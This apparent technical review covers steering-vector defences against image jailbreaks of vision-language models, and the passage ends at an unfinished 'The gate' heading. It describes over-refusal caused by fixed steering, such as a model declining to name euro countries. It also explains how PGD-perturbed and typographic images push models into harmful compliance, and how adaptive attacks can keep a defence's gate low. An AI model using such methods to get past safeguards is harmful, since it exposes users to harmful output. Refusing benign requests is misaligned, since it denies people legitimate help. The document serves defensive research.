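# Input-conditioned steering vectors as a defence against image jailbreaks of vision-language models

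## Image jailbreaks and activation steering: the background

Input-conditioned steering is a family of defences for vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. Some images, called jailbreaks, make such a model comply with harmful requests that it would refuse if they arrived as text alone. While the model writes its answer, the defences shift the numbers it computes internally along a chosen direction, the steering vector. The size of the shift depends on the input, so a holiday photograph with an ordinary question should cause almost none. Researchers have mostly tried these defences on open-weight models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, including LLaVA-v1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL.

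### How an image reaches the language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and represents each token as a vector. A vision-language model adds an encoder that turns an image into more vectors of the same kind, called visual tokens. In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the combined input as [Z, X], where Z is the visual tokens and X is the text. The language model generates its answer from this sequence one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, so an image can influence a refusal by the same route as text.

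The language model in a vision-language model usually learned from text to refuse harmful requests. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, suggest that because developers train the vision and language parts separately, inputs with images produce internal representations that the safety training did not cover. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the 1,110 malicious queries of the VLSafe dataset, each with a harmless image that the query did not need, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether the answers were refusals. With the original images, 61.53% of answers were unsafe. The rate was 56.87% with a blank image, 5.52% with a caption instead of an image, and 1.91% with the query alone. A blank image raised the rate nearly as much as the original did, so the content of the images is unlikely to have been the main cause.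 On a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, 21.52% of answers were unsafe with images and 12.73% without, a smaller gap.

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests using the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Accuracy was about 90% on text and about 65% on inputs with images. When they applied the text-trained classifier to inputs with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. They concluded that images shift the model's internal state towards the region associated with safe requests. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, disagree. When they kept the harmful wording in the text, they found that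 the internal states for harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs separated almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the jailbroken answers also contained safety warnings. They argue that the model's internal state still reflects the harmfulness of the request, but the model fails to refuse.

Wei and colleagues object that earlier work moved the harmful content from the text into the image, so the effect of the image can't be separated from the effect of vaguer wording. The objection is fair in general, but it applies less to the classifier experiment, in which Zou and colleagues kept the prompt the same and replaced only the image with a caption. Both groups find that an image shifts the model's state along a measurable direction and that larger shifts are associated with more jailbreaks, which is enough to start developing a steering defence.

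*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer open and proprietary models, with GPT-5 as the judge. The models' average attack success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. In the paper's comparison of image types, harmful requests succeeded 34.77% of the time with no image, 36.96% with a blank image and 47.73% with a picture of an authorisation document. The large effect of a blank image therefore seems limited to LLaVA-1.5 and its contemporaries. Most of the evidence for steering defences also comes from that generation.

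### Two kinds of attack

A perturbation attack alters the pixels of an image until the model complies. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that makes a compliant answer more probable, while keeping the total change to each pixel value within a fixed limit, ε. At ε = 16/255, no value may change by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255, about 6% of the range. An unconstrained attack has no such limit.

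In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) paired 110 harmful prompts with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and Qwen2-VL-7B gave no harmful answers. When they used PGD images at ε = 16/255 instead, it gave harmful answers 67.27% of the time. The same change raised MiniGPT-4-13B's rate from 24.55% to 44.55%.

A structured attack puts the harmful part of the request into the image, as written words or a depicted scene, and leaves the text bland, without optimising any pixels. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the request "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" becomes "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", next to an image of hacking. Zou and colleagues report a 28.36% increase in successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B when the harmful content moved from text to image this way.

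The more recent *MMJailBench* presented the same instructions both as text and as writing in an image, with 130,560 responses for each. The image version succeeded less often (40.59% against 50.70%). Misreading explains little of the gap, which persisted when cases in which the model had misunderstood the input were left out. But the direction of the effect varied between models, so a defender cannot assume that either form of attack is less effective.

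### Activations and directions

The model passes each token through a stack of layers. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) describe how each layer transforms the vector it receives and combines the result with its input, so later layers build on earlier ones. The vector a layer holds for one token is called an activation, written h below. In the Llama 2 model they use as an example, h consists of 4,096 numbers. The activation in the last layer determines the next token.

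Activation steering rests on the observation that some traits of behaviour correspond to directions in this space. The simplest way to find one is the mean difference. One collects the activations at a given layer for two contrasting sets of inputs, A and B, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h over A) − mean(h over B)

What the two sets share tends to cancel, and v points from B towards A. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) obtained a refusal direction for text-only models from just 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. They compared the direction with the model's output vocabulary to interpret it. The closest words for the middle layers of Llama2-7b-chat included "cannot", "impossible" and "rejected", but those for the early and late layers had no evident connection with refusal.

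A defence adds a direction of this kind if it points towards refusal and subtracts it if it points towards harmful compliance. The two directions differ only in sign, but papers do not agree on a convention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), for instance, a positive coefficient on the refusal vector induces refusal and a negative one induces compliance.

The projection of an activation h onto a direction v measures how much of v the activation contains. It equals h·v/‖v‖, where h·v is the dot product and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If h is (3, 4) and v points along the first axis, the projection is 3. Dividing this by the length of h, which is 5, gives 0.6, the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine does not depend on the length of h. Wei and colleagues use projection to isolate the harmful part of an image's effect. They take the direction from the average activation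 of refused inputs to that of jailbroken inputs, then project the change caused by adding the image onto this direction. The projection is larger for jailbroken inputs than for refused ones, and near zero for harmless ones.

### Fixed steering and its defect

Suppose that v points towards harmful compliance. The plainest defence subtracts a fixed amount of it from the activation while the model generates:

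h' = h − α·v/‖v‖

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength. The trouble is that nothing in the subtracted term depends on h. If one projects both sides onto v, the result is

h'·v/‖v‖ = h·v/‖v‖ − α

so every input, whatever its content, loses exactly α along the harmful direction. Take a harmful input with a projection of 9, a harmless one with a projection of 2, and α = 6. After steering they stand at 3 and −4. The gap between them is still 7, and the harmless input, which contained little of the direction in the first place, now lies well on the other side of zero. The update slides the whole cloud of activations without pulling its parts any further asunder.

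A fixed steering vector often shifts harmless inputs far enough to impair the model's responses to them. When Lee and colleagues added a fixed refusal vector to Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, the model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Zhu and colleagues plotted a vision-language model's activations before and after such steering and found that the harmless ones moved along with the rest. Wang and colleagues varied α on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL and found that fixed steering could defend well against PGD images but tended to lower the models' scores on ordinary visual questions.

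### The gate

The proposed remedy is to let the input set the strength. In its general form the update becomes

h' = h − g·α·v/‖v‖

where g is the gate, a number computed from the input that should be near zero for harmless inputs and large for harmful ones. The derivation above then no longer goes through, because the two inputs lose different amounts. Of course the burden now falls on g. A gate that misses an attack leaves the model as it was, and one that fires on a harmless question brings back the old defect for that question.

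Input-conditioned steering has a short history in text-only models. SCANS, from August 2024, aims to reduce excessive refusal. It appends a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the query and measures how the activation changes from the end of the query to the end of the opening. It then compares this change with the average change for known harmful queries. If the similarity is below a threshold, SCANS subtracts the refusal vector; otherwise it adds it. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusal, false refusals by Llama2-7b-chat fell from 58.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 100% to 93.5%, or about 13 of 200 prompts, which is a real drawback for a safety method.

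Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues published a month later, turns steering on or off depending on the request. It uses a condition vector, extracted from harmful and harmless prompts, to detect the kind of request, and a separate refusal vector to change the model's behaviour. At a chosen layer, CAST measures the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto the condition vector. If the similarity passes a threshold, the refusal vector applies in full; otherwise, the model runs unaltered. In Lee and colleagues' test on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, CAST raised Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0 to 2.2% on harmless ones. Later methods allow partial steering. *GAPS* (2026), for example, uses a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1 and can change from token to token.

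Wang and colleagues found that steering vectors built from textual jailbreak templates were not enough to counter PGD images. Their system, ASTRA, derives its vector from adversarial images and uses the angle between the activation and that vector to control the steering.

### Measures and test sets

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another model, counts as answered harmfully. The criterion varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use a classifier from the HarmBench project. The MMJailBench team has GPT-5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or a 5 as a success. Liu and colleagues' judge equates safety with refusal. ASR figures from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even when they test the same model.

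Small differences in ASR between defences may reflect only a handful of answers, since a single answer changes the ASR by 0.9 points with 110 prompts and by 1.8 points with 55.

The toxicity score is the average rating that the Detoxify classifier gives to a model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is often reported as a percentage. Some models score high even without an attack, so a score should be compared with the same model's score on unaltered images. In Wang and colleagues' toxicity test, LLaVA-v1.5-13B scored 75.00% with ordinary photographs and 83.70% with PGD images at ε = 16/255.

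Six test sets recur in this literature:

- AdvBench is a collection of harmful instructions.
- RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations.
- MM-SafetyBench pairs mild text with images that carry the malicious content as a generated scene, as printed words or as both.
- JailbreakBench supplies further harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences.
- MM-Vet poses open-ended questions about images, which GPT-4 marks, and shows whether a defence has damaged ordinary ability.
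- XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming vocabulary ("kill" the lights, say), and 200 unsafe ones.

### Known, unseen and adaptive attacks

How much a low ASR shows about a defence depends on which attacks were used to build it. In a test on known attacks, the test images are made by the same procedure as the images used to build the steering vector. Wang and colleagues built their vectors from 16 PGD images and tested them on other PGD images made from photographs of the same ImageNet classes. This is the easiest test to pass, and it cannot show whether a vector represents harm or the traces of PGD.

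A test on unseen attacks keeps the vector and its settings fixed but changes the kind of attack, slightly or greatly. Wang and colleagues' unseen set includes PGD on other kinds of images, such as stripes and sketches, as well as different optimisation methods, structured images from MM-SafetyBench and text-only attacks. Success on the sketches is weak evidence of success on the structured images, although both count as transfer.

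In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the image against the model with the defence switched on. In Wang and colleagues' test, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the steering vector and every setting of the gate, and runs PGD on the defended model. The attacker can therefore search for an image that both elicits a harmful answer and keeps the gate low, a case that neither of the other tests covers.

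## ASTRA: a harmful direction built from adversarial images

To build ASTRA's steering vector, a defender first has to attack the model with adversarial images. Wang and colleagues, who presented ASTRA at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025, make 16 such images and identify the visual tokens in each that cause harmful answers. The steering vector is the average change in activation that those tokens cause. While the model answers a user, ASTRA measures how strongly the current activation points in the vector's direction and subtracts more of the vector when the measurement is higher.

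### Finding the visual tokens that matter

The 16 images start as ImageNet photographs. For the jailbreak version of the vector, Wang and colleagues run PGD on the photographs for 2,500 steps, using 416 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 415 from Anthropic-HHH, a collection of red-teaming prompts. Each instruction is paired with an affirmative reply as PGD's target. An image optimised on so many instructions tends to work on other harmful requests too. A second version, meant for toxic text, comes from images optimised on 66 toxic queries. Wang and colleagues build both versions at four attack strengths (ε = 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and unconstrained), which makes eight vectors for each model.

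Some parts of an adversarial image contribute more to the jailbreak than others. To find them, Wang and colleagues mask random subsets of the visual tokens and record how the probability of compliance changes. A masking pattern g is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each visual token, and a zero masks the token. For each pattern they compute

f(g) = log P(r | the visual tokens that g leaves, a harmful instruction)

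where r is a compliant opening that begins with "Sure". The probability of r is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum that the model can supply in a single forward pass. The model does not have to write an answer and nobody has to judge one. If f(g) stays high, the remaining tokens are still enough to produce compliance. If it drops, the masking has removed something that the attack needed.

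They try 96 random patterns for each pairing of an image with an instruction, then fit a linear model to the results:

f̂(g) = b + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Each weight w estimates how much one token adds to the log-probability of compliance. The fitting method, Lasso, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (f(gᵢ) − f̂(gᵢ))² + λ·Σ |wⱼ|

The first sum is the ordinary squared error over the 96 patterns. The second grows with the size of the weights, so tokens with little influence get a weight of exactly zero. An image may have more visual tokens than there are patterns, and squared error alone would then not determine a unique set of weights. Lasso addresses this with the assumption that a fairly small number of tokens have most of the influence.

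Suppose the log-probability averages −4 across the patterns that keep a certain token and −9 across those that mask it. The other tokens vary at random, so their effects roughly cancel, and this token gets a weight a little below 5. A difference of 5 in the logarithm means the compliant opening is about 150 times as probable with the token as without it.

A linear model cannot represent interactions between tokens. If either of two tokens is enough to trigger compliance, masking one makes no difference while the other remains, and each gets only about half the weight it would have had alone. A separate problem is that a token might score highly only because of the wording of one request. Wang and colleagues guard against this by running the attribution three times per image with different harmful instructions.

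The ASTRA paper describes the construction as needing little compute, only a few inference passes. With 16 images, three attributions per image and 96 patterns per attribution, one vector takes 4,608 forward passes, which is still modest. That count excludes making the images. If each image takes the full 2,500 PGD steps, the set takes 40,000, and every step also needs a backward pass. The defender must also have the model's weights and repeat the work for every new model, but the procedure does not require retraining the model or having people label data.

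### From tokens to a vector

The next step is to mask the 15 tokens with the highest weights and see what their absence does to the model's activations. In symbols,

v = mean over the 16 images of [a(all visual tokens, empty query) − a(visual tokens without the top 15, empty query)]

where a is the activation of the last input token at a chosen layer. Wang and colleagues use layer 14 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 20 in the two 13-billion-parameter models. This is a mean difference like any other, except that the two contrasting sets contain the same images. The photographed object and the formatting of the chat appear on both sides and largely cancel, so v should consist mostly of what the 15 tokens contribute.

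The query in this step is empty. The harmful instruction was used only for the attribution, and the model now receives just the image and the fixed text of the chat format. Wang and colleagues do this so that the vector does not overfit to particular instructions. If the query asked for malware, the difference would also reflect how the image changes the model's handling of malware. With no query, the two sides differ only in the 15 visual tokens. The drawback is that v will not include any effect that arises only when the image and a request act together.

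Wang and colleagues tested the quality of the vector in two ways in the supplement. They varied the number of adversarial images on LLaVA-v1.5 and found that the defence stopped improving after a modest number. This supports using 16 images of this type, but it doesn't show whether they represent other attacks. They also added v to MiniGPT-4's activations and subtracted it from them without any gate, each time at 0.8 times the activation's length. In suitable middle and late layers, the sign determined which way the output shifted. A direction that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to do this, so the test is fairly good evidence that v is related to harmful content.

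### The gate and its calibration

The simplest gate would use the cosine of the angle between the activation and the vector:

h' = h − α·max(cos(h, v), 0)·v/‖v‖

If h has no positive component along v, the maximum is zero and the activation does not change. Wang and colleagues found that this test does not separate inputs well, because a model's activations tend to cluster around a point far from the origin, so they all lie in nearly the same direction from it.

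A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the harmful direction be v = (1, 0), and let the activations cluster around (10, 10). One input's activation is (11, 10), slightly towards harm, and another's is (9, 10), slightly away from it. Their cosines with v are 0.74 and 0.67, so a gate based on these numbers would steer both inputs by almost the same amount, which is close to fixed steering. Subtracting the centre of the cluster first changes the activations to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their cosines to +1 and −1. The gate would then steer the first input at full strength and not steer the second.

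ASTRA makes this correction with a calibration activation, h0, which is the average activation over ordinary inputs. The full update is

h' = h − α·max(cos(h − h0, v)·‖h‖, 0)·v/‖v‖

Subtracting h0 from v is unnecessary because v is already a difference between two activations, so their common centre cancels. The factor ‖h‖ makes the shift proportional to the length of the activation.

If α = 7, a value that Wang and colleagues use, and ‖h‖ = 100, an input with a calibrated cosine of 0.05 shifts by 7 × 0.05 × 100 = 35. An input with a cosine of 0.01 shifts by 7, and one with a cosine of −0.02 does not shift at all. The shift is therefore proportional to the cosine whenever the cosine is positive. Unlike CAST's gate, this gate has no threshold below which a positive cosine counts as harmless.

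The lack of a margin matters because small positive cosines are common. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine with v of about 0.016 in size, and it is positive half the time. With α = 7, a positive cosine of that size shifts the activation by 11% of its length. Real activations do not point in random directions, so this figure is only a rough guide. Still, the formula does not guarantee that harmless inputs are protected, because that depends on where their activations lie relative to v.

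The update also reverses the harmful component rather than only removing it. Suppose that both activations lie 60 units from h0. The first activation's component along v, measured from h0, is 0.05 × 60 = 3, and a shift of 35 takes it to −32. The second's goes from 0.6 to −6.4. The input that leaned furthest towards harm therefore ends up furthest on the other side, whereas fixed steering would have kept the distance between the two inputs the same. Overshooting is also risky because, with α = 7, a cosine of about 0.14 would produce a shift as long as the activation itself, and it is hard to predict what a model will write after a change of that size.

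ASTRA steers the activations of only the tokens the model generates, not those of the input, so the cosine can change as the answer proceeds. In one published example, LLaVA-v1.5 had to continue a sentence that contained an insult. The defended model copied the sentence up to the first letter of the insult, then stopped and described a lizard in the image instead.

Another weak point is h0. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that h0 comes from a large number of test inputs, but according to the supplement they used 21 ImageNet images, each with the question "What is the image about?", and averaged over the tokens that the model generated in reply. h0 is therefore the centre of the model's activations when it describes photographs. A user who uploads a chart and asks for a calculation may produce activations far from that centre for reasons unrelated to harm, and if those activations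 happen to lean towards v, the model is steered anyway. Wang and colleagues tested the gate with and without calibration but did not test other choices of h0.

### Results on known attacks

For the main test, Wang and colleagues made 30 new PGD images and paired them at random with 110 harmful prompts from AdvBench and Anthropic-HHH. None of the prompts had been used to build the vectors. They scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier. For toxicity, they used 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the answers with the Detoxify classifier. They chose α for each model on a separate validation set with 25 further PGD images and its own prompts. The chosen value was 5 or 7 for MiniGPT-4, 7 for Qwen2-VL, and 10 or 15 for LLaVA-v1.5.

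The conditions favour the defence, because these are known attacks and in each case the vector comes from images with the same ε as the test images. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, without and with ASTRA.

| Model | Clean photographs, no defence | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 24.55 | 44.55 → 9.09 | 47.27 → 13.18 | 49.09 → 15.46 | 53.64 → 9.09 |
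| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.00 | 67.27 → 6.06 | 70.46 → 5.00 | 71.82 → 18.18 | 76.36 → 15.45 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 13.64 | 51.82 → 4.55 | 56.36 → 10.91 | 55.45 → 13.64 | 53.64 → 12.43 |

On Qwen2-VL at ε = 16/255, the number of harmful answers falls from 74 to about 7 in 110. The reported 6.06% of 110 is not a whole number, so some entries are presumably averages over repeated runs. All twelve reductions are far larger than chance could explain; the smallest is about 34 percentage points. But ten harmful answers in 110 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, so a rise from 9% to 15% between one attack strength and the next in the same row is weak evidence of a real difference.

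On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA removes most of the attack's effect. On MiniGPT-4, it brings the rate under every attack below the undefended model's rate with clean photographs.

The toxicity scores also imply that the vector suppresses more than the effect of the perturbation. Under attack, MiniGPT-4 with ASTRA scored between 4.48% and 11.30%, whereas the undefended model scored 30.65% on clean photographs. If ASTRA had only undone the perturbation, the score should have returned to about 30%. The other two models also scored lower under attack with ASTRA than they did undefended on clean photographs. Qwen2-VL scored between 0.07% and 15.52%, against 38.52%, and LLaVA-v1.5 scored between 25.10% and 43.13%, against 75.00%.

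One explanation is that v contains a general component of harmful or toxic text, which the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts would evoke with any image. Another is that strong steering diverts the model from the prompt, and an answer about something else is rarely toxic. The paper's examples give some support to the second explanation. When asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices, the defended LLaVA-v1.5 described a lizard on a branch and said someone might have edited the picture. The defended MiniGPT-4, asked to write a computer virus, replied that the image was not showing up and that it did not understand the question. The defended Qwen2-VL, however, gave an ordinary refusal when asked how to obtain illegal drugs.

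The HarmBench classifier rightly counts all three as harmless, and they are also fluent. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model rates as less probable and rises steeply when text breaks down into nonsense. On the jailbreak prompts with PGD images, steering raised it from 3.95 to 5.82 for MiniGPT-4, from 3.68 to 8.59 for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 6.80 to 8.86 for Qwen2-VL. Subtracting the harmful direction therefore leaves the language intact but does not reliably produce a refusal. This makes little practical difference for a harmful request, but if the gate steers a harmless request by mistake, an irrelevant description may be worse than a refusal because it gives the user no hint of what went wrong.

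Wang and colleagues do not report a toxicity score for the defended models on clean photographs. That score would have helped to choose between the two explanations. If the defence lowered toxicity there too, the gate must be responding to the toxic text itself; otherwise, the adversarial image must be opening it.

ASTRA compares well with defences that work outside the model. Wang and colleagues tested three. Self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the system prompt, ECSO converts images that seem unsafe into text, and JailGuard perturbs the image several times and checks whether the answers diverge. On Qwen2-VL at ε = 16/255, the attack success rate was 50.00% with Self-reminder, 30.00% with ECSO, 19.09% with JailGuard and 6.06% with ASTRA. JailGuard matched ASTRA at 15.45% when the attack was unconstrained. ASTRA's speed advantage is more consistent. JailGuard has to generate nine answers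 and took 1,558 milliseconds per token on MiniGPT-4, compared with 173.8 for ASTRA and 173.2 for the undefended model.

### Vectors built from text

Taking a steering vector from text, as SCANS and CAST do, would avoid the need to make adversarial images. Wang and colleagues tried two such vectors, both modelled on earlier work with text-only models. One points towards refusal, and the other comes from textual jailbreak templates, which are stock wordings that people wrap around a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

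At ε = 16/255, the refusal vector more than halved the attack success rate on all three models, to 20.00% on MiniGPT-4, 29.09% on Qwen2-VL and 23.64% on LLaVA-v1.5. ASTRA's rate was less than half as high on each model. Wang and colleagues repeat the common objection that the refusal vector also acts on harmless inputs, but they report no refusal rates of their own for it.

The template vector did worse overall, but its results varied by model. On Qwen2-VL it had no effect on jailbreaks (68.18%, compared with 67.27% without a defence) and seemed to make toxicity worse, with the score rising from 50.50% to 66.74%. On MiniGPT-4 it lowered the attack success rate only to 33.64%. On LLaVA-v1.5, however, it matched the refusal vector against jailbreaks and did better against toxicity, with a score of 52.61% compared with 66.72%.

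Wang and colleagues take these results to mean that textual and visual jailbreaks exploit different mechanisms. The Qwen2-VL figures fit that view, but the LLaVA-v1.5 figures do not fit it very well. The view is also in tension with their explanation of why ASTRA helps against some text-only attacks, which is that all jailbreaks eventually pass through a common harmful direction. If such a direction existed, a good sample of textual jailbreaks should reveal it too. A more modest reading is that the template vector estimates the direction poorly in some models.

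Text-derived steering traditionally uses a fixed strength, and the remark that the refusal vector acts on all inputs suggests that Wang and colleagues applied it this way. If so, the comparison has another limitation, because ASTRA differs from the text-derived methods in both the gate and the source of the vector. A text-derived vector with ASTRA's calibrated gate would have been the natural control.

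### Which parts of the method do the work

The ablation study, on Qwen2-VL, comes closer to separating the two. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of vector. The attributed vector is the one described above. The whole-image vector is the activation for an adversarial image minus the activation for an empty image, so it includes everything in the picture. The random vector is Gaussian noise. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

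| Vector | Calibration | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 67.27 | 70.46 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| Random | yes | 64.55 | 67.27 | 69.09 | 76.36 |
| Whole image | no | 60.91 | 44.55 | 63.64 | 75.45 |
| Attributed | no | 50.00 | 24.55 | 51.82 | 72.73 |
| Whole image | yes | 46.82 | 47.28 | 42.73 | 22.73 |
| Attributed | yes | 6.06 | 5.00 | 18.18 | 15.45 |

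At ε = 16/255, attribution and calibration work much better together than alone. Compared with the uncalibrated whole-image vector, attribution lowers the rate by about 11 points, calibration by about 14, and the two together by about 55. This is probably because calibration makes the cosine sensitive to small differences between inputs, which is useful only if v points the right way, and an accurate v helps little when every input has much the same cosine with it.

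Whether calibration or attribution helps more depends on the strength of the attack. Against unconstrained images, calibration alone cuts the rate for the whole-image vector from 75.45% to 22.73%, and adding attribution lowers it by only another 7 points. At ε = 32/255, calibration does nothing for the whole-image vector, while attribution without calibration cuts the rate to 24.55%. One model and 110 prompts are too little evidence for a general explanation of this pattern, but they do show that skipping either step is risky.

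The toxicity scores follow much the same pattern. At ε = 16/255, the undefended model scores 50.50%. Steering with the attributed vector lowers this to 40.49% without calibration and 15.52% with it, while the calibrated whole-image vector lowers it to 37.70%.

Steering with a random vector did not stop the attack, but this control does not rule out the possibility that any sufficiently large shift would. The gate depends on the cosine between the activation and the vector, which is usually very small for a random vector, so the shift was probably much smaller than it was with v. To rule out that possibility, the random shift would have to be as large as ASTRA's.

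The whole-image vector is also a weak baseline, because subtracting the activation for an empty image leaves the content of the photograph in the vector along with the effect of the attack. The defender made the adversarial images and still has the original photographs, so subtracting the activation for the original photograph would isolate the perturbation without 96 maskings or a Lasso fit. The study tests neither this vector nor one obtained by masking 15 tokens at random. It shows that attribution works better than a crude contrast, but not whether a simple, well-chosen contrast would do as well.

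### Repetitions by other groups

Later papers often cite ASTRA's results, but few independently confirm them. Zhu and colleagues use the same test design for their own method, NullSteer, including the 16 images for construction and the 30 for testing. Their figures for ASTRA match the originals to the second decimal place. They evidently reused those figures, because MiniGPT-4 samples its answers at a temperature of 1 and a new run would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers.

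*Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports more informative results for ASTRA on the same three models. It also uses the HarmBench classifier, but it separates the two sources of harmful prompts. On AdvBench prompts, ASTRA reduced the attack success rate from 19.19–75.00% without a defence to 5.76–7.69%. On the Anthropic prompts, it did as well for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL but only reduced the rate for LLaVA-v1.5 from 74.00% to 24.13%, so a combined figure can hide a large difference between the two sources.

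The toxicity results for LLaVA-v1.5 disagree. Wang and colleagues reported a fall from 83.70% to 36.02% at ε = 16/255, but Wu and colleagues found a fall from 85.74% to only 81.44%. Wu and colleagues were proposing a competing method and had less reason to optimise ASTRA's performance, although they used the same layers and similar values of α. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reported uneven results, using 40 requests per attack. ASTRA cut the success rate of one optimised-image attack on LLaVA-v1.5 from 50% to 2.5%, but reduced that of another on MiniGPT-4 only from 97.5% to 92.5%.

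Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA caused almost no loss on ordinary tasks. MM-Vet scores on 100 questions went from 19.40 to 20.62 for MiniGPT-4, from 32.62 to 30.55 for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 49.13 to 48.66 for Qwen2-VL, and refusals of the 250 safe XSTest prompts did not increase. Wu and colleagues report the same two scores for Qwen2-VL but much larger drops for the other models, from 32.58 to 17.70 for MiniGPT-4 and from 28.60 to 14.90 for LLaVA-v1.5.

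## SafeSteer: a safety subspace and a harm classifier

ASTRA applies the same steering vector to every input and varies only its strength. SafeSteer, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2025, computes a new vector for each input from the change that a safety prefix makes to the model's activations. It then damps the part of the vector that looks like noise, and a small classifier sets how strongly to steer and in which direction. (A decoding-level defence by Xinyi Zeng, Yang and colleagues has the same name but is a different method.)

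Zeng and colleagues argue that averaging activation differences over many inputs, as ASTRA and SCANS do, blends several kinds of change into one imprecise direction.

### A vector for each input

The safety prefix, s, is a fixed piece of text such as "As an AI assistant, …". For an image I and a text T, SafeSteer takes the activation at a chosen layer with the prefix and without it, and subtracts:

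v_raw = a(I, T + s) − a(I, T)

The prefix comes after the user's text, and Zeng and colleagues describe it as applied to the model's response, so it is probably the opening words of an answer that the model has to continue.

The image and the question appear on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancel. ASTRA built its vector with an empty query, but here the user's request is present, so v_raw can include effects that arise only when the prefix is combined with that request. For example, the prefix may bring the model closer to refusing a request for malware, but only make its tone more formal when the request is to count the apples in a photograph. In both cases, v_raw also contains effects of the prefix's wording that are unrelated to safety.

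### The safety subspace

To separate the useful part of v_raw from the rest, Zeng and colleagues collect raw vectors from a set of malicious and harmless inputs in advance and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. They then apply singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix:

A = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The first column is the direction along which the raw vectors have the largest total squared projection. Each later column is the direction with the largest total among those perpendicular to all the earlier columns. SafeSteer keeps the first few columns as a matrix B, and these columns span the safety subspace.

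For example, three inputs might have the two-dimensional raw vectors (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 50, of which 48 (96%) lies along the first axis, so a one-dimensional subspace would be that axis. The prefix moves all three inputs by the same amount along it, and only the second component of the movement differs between inputs.

In this example the top direction is also the direction of the plain average, (4, 0). This usually happens when the vectors have a lot in common, unless their average is subtracted before the decomposition. Zeng and colleagues do not describe such a step, so the safety subspace probably includes a direction close to that of the average they criticise, along with a few others.

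The decomposition uses no harm labels. It ranks directions only by size, so if the prefix mostly made answers more formal, the top direction would represent formality. Cao and colleagues used the model's vocabulary to interpret their refusal direction, whereas Zeng and colleagues rely on behavioural evidence. On LLaVA-v1.5, a five-dimensional subspace gave the lowest attack success rate and the highest utility score. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poorer results with more dimensions to added noise, which is plausible, but any low-dimensional summary of the prefix's effect could show the same pattern.

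For a new input, SafeSteer splits the raw vector into its projection onto the subspace and a remainder, then recombines them with different weights:

v_proj = BBᵀ·v_raw

v_res = v_raw − v_proj

v_final = γ_amp·v_proj + γ_sup·v_res

The amplification factor γ_amp is greater than 1, and the suppression factor γ_sup is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose that v_raw = (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, (1, 0). The projection is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, the refined vector is

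1.5·(3, 0) + 0.5·(0, 4) = (4.5, 2)

The raw vector's cosine with the subspace was 3/5 = 0.60. The refined vector has a length of about 4.92, so its cosine is 4.5/4.92 = 0.91, which means refinement has turned the vector most of the way towards the subspace.

SafeSteer later divides v_final by its length, so only the ratio of the two factors matters. Factors of 3 and 1 would give (9, 4), which points the same way as (4.5, 2). How far the vector turns also depends on its starting direction. With a ratio of 3, a raw vector whose cosine with the subspace is 0.10 ends with a cosine of only 0.29, and most of it still lies outside the subspace. A suppression factor of zero would remove the part outside the subspace.

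### The gate

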